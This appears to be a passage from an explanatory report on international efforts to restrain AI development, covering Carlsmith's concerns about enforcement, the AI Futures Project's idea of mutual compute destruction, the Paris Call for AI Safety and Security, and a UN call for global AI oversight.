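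Some ways of enforcing restraint could themselves be dangerous. Carlsmith worries most about plans that put all advanced AI into one project, or that rely on one country's military supremacy to stop everyone else. He also takes seriously the risk that democracies would lose ground to authoritarian states. He still supports working on restraint, because political will may change as the evidence does, but he rejects the advice to abandon safety research and campaign only for a ban. If a pause can last only a few years, it is worth having because of the safety research done during it. An agreement can also leave a large stock of unused chips, and the AI Futures Project fears that AI would then advance very fast if the agreement collapsed. It has proposed letting the parties destroy one another's computing power in that event.

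Existing international initiatives are far less demanding. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the Call contains no deadlines or common risk limits. Shared alerts may improve everyone's evidence about AI, but the Call gives signatories no reason to slow down when a rival does not.

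Two weeks later, the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Independent oversight could provide the verification that the Paris Call lacks. The framework could restrain a race only if it also set a measurable limit and a penalty for crossing it, and the United States and China accepted both.
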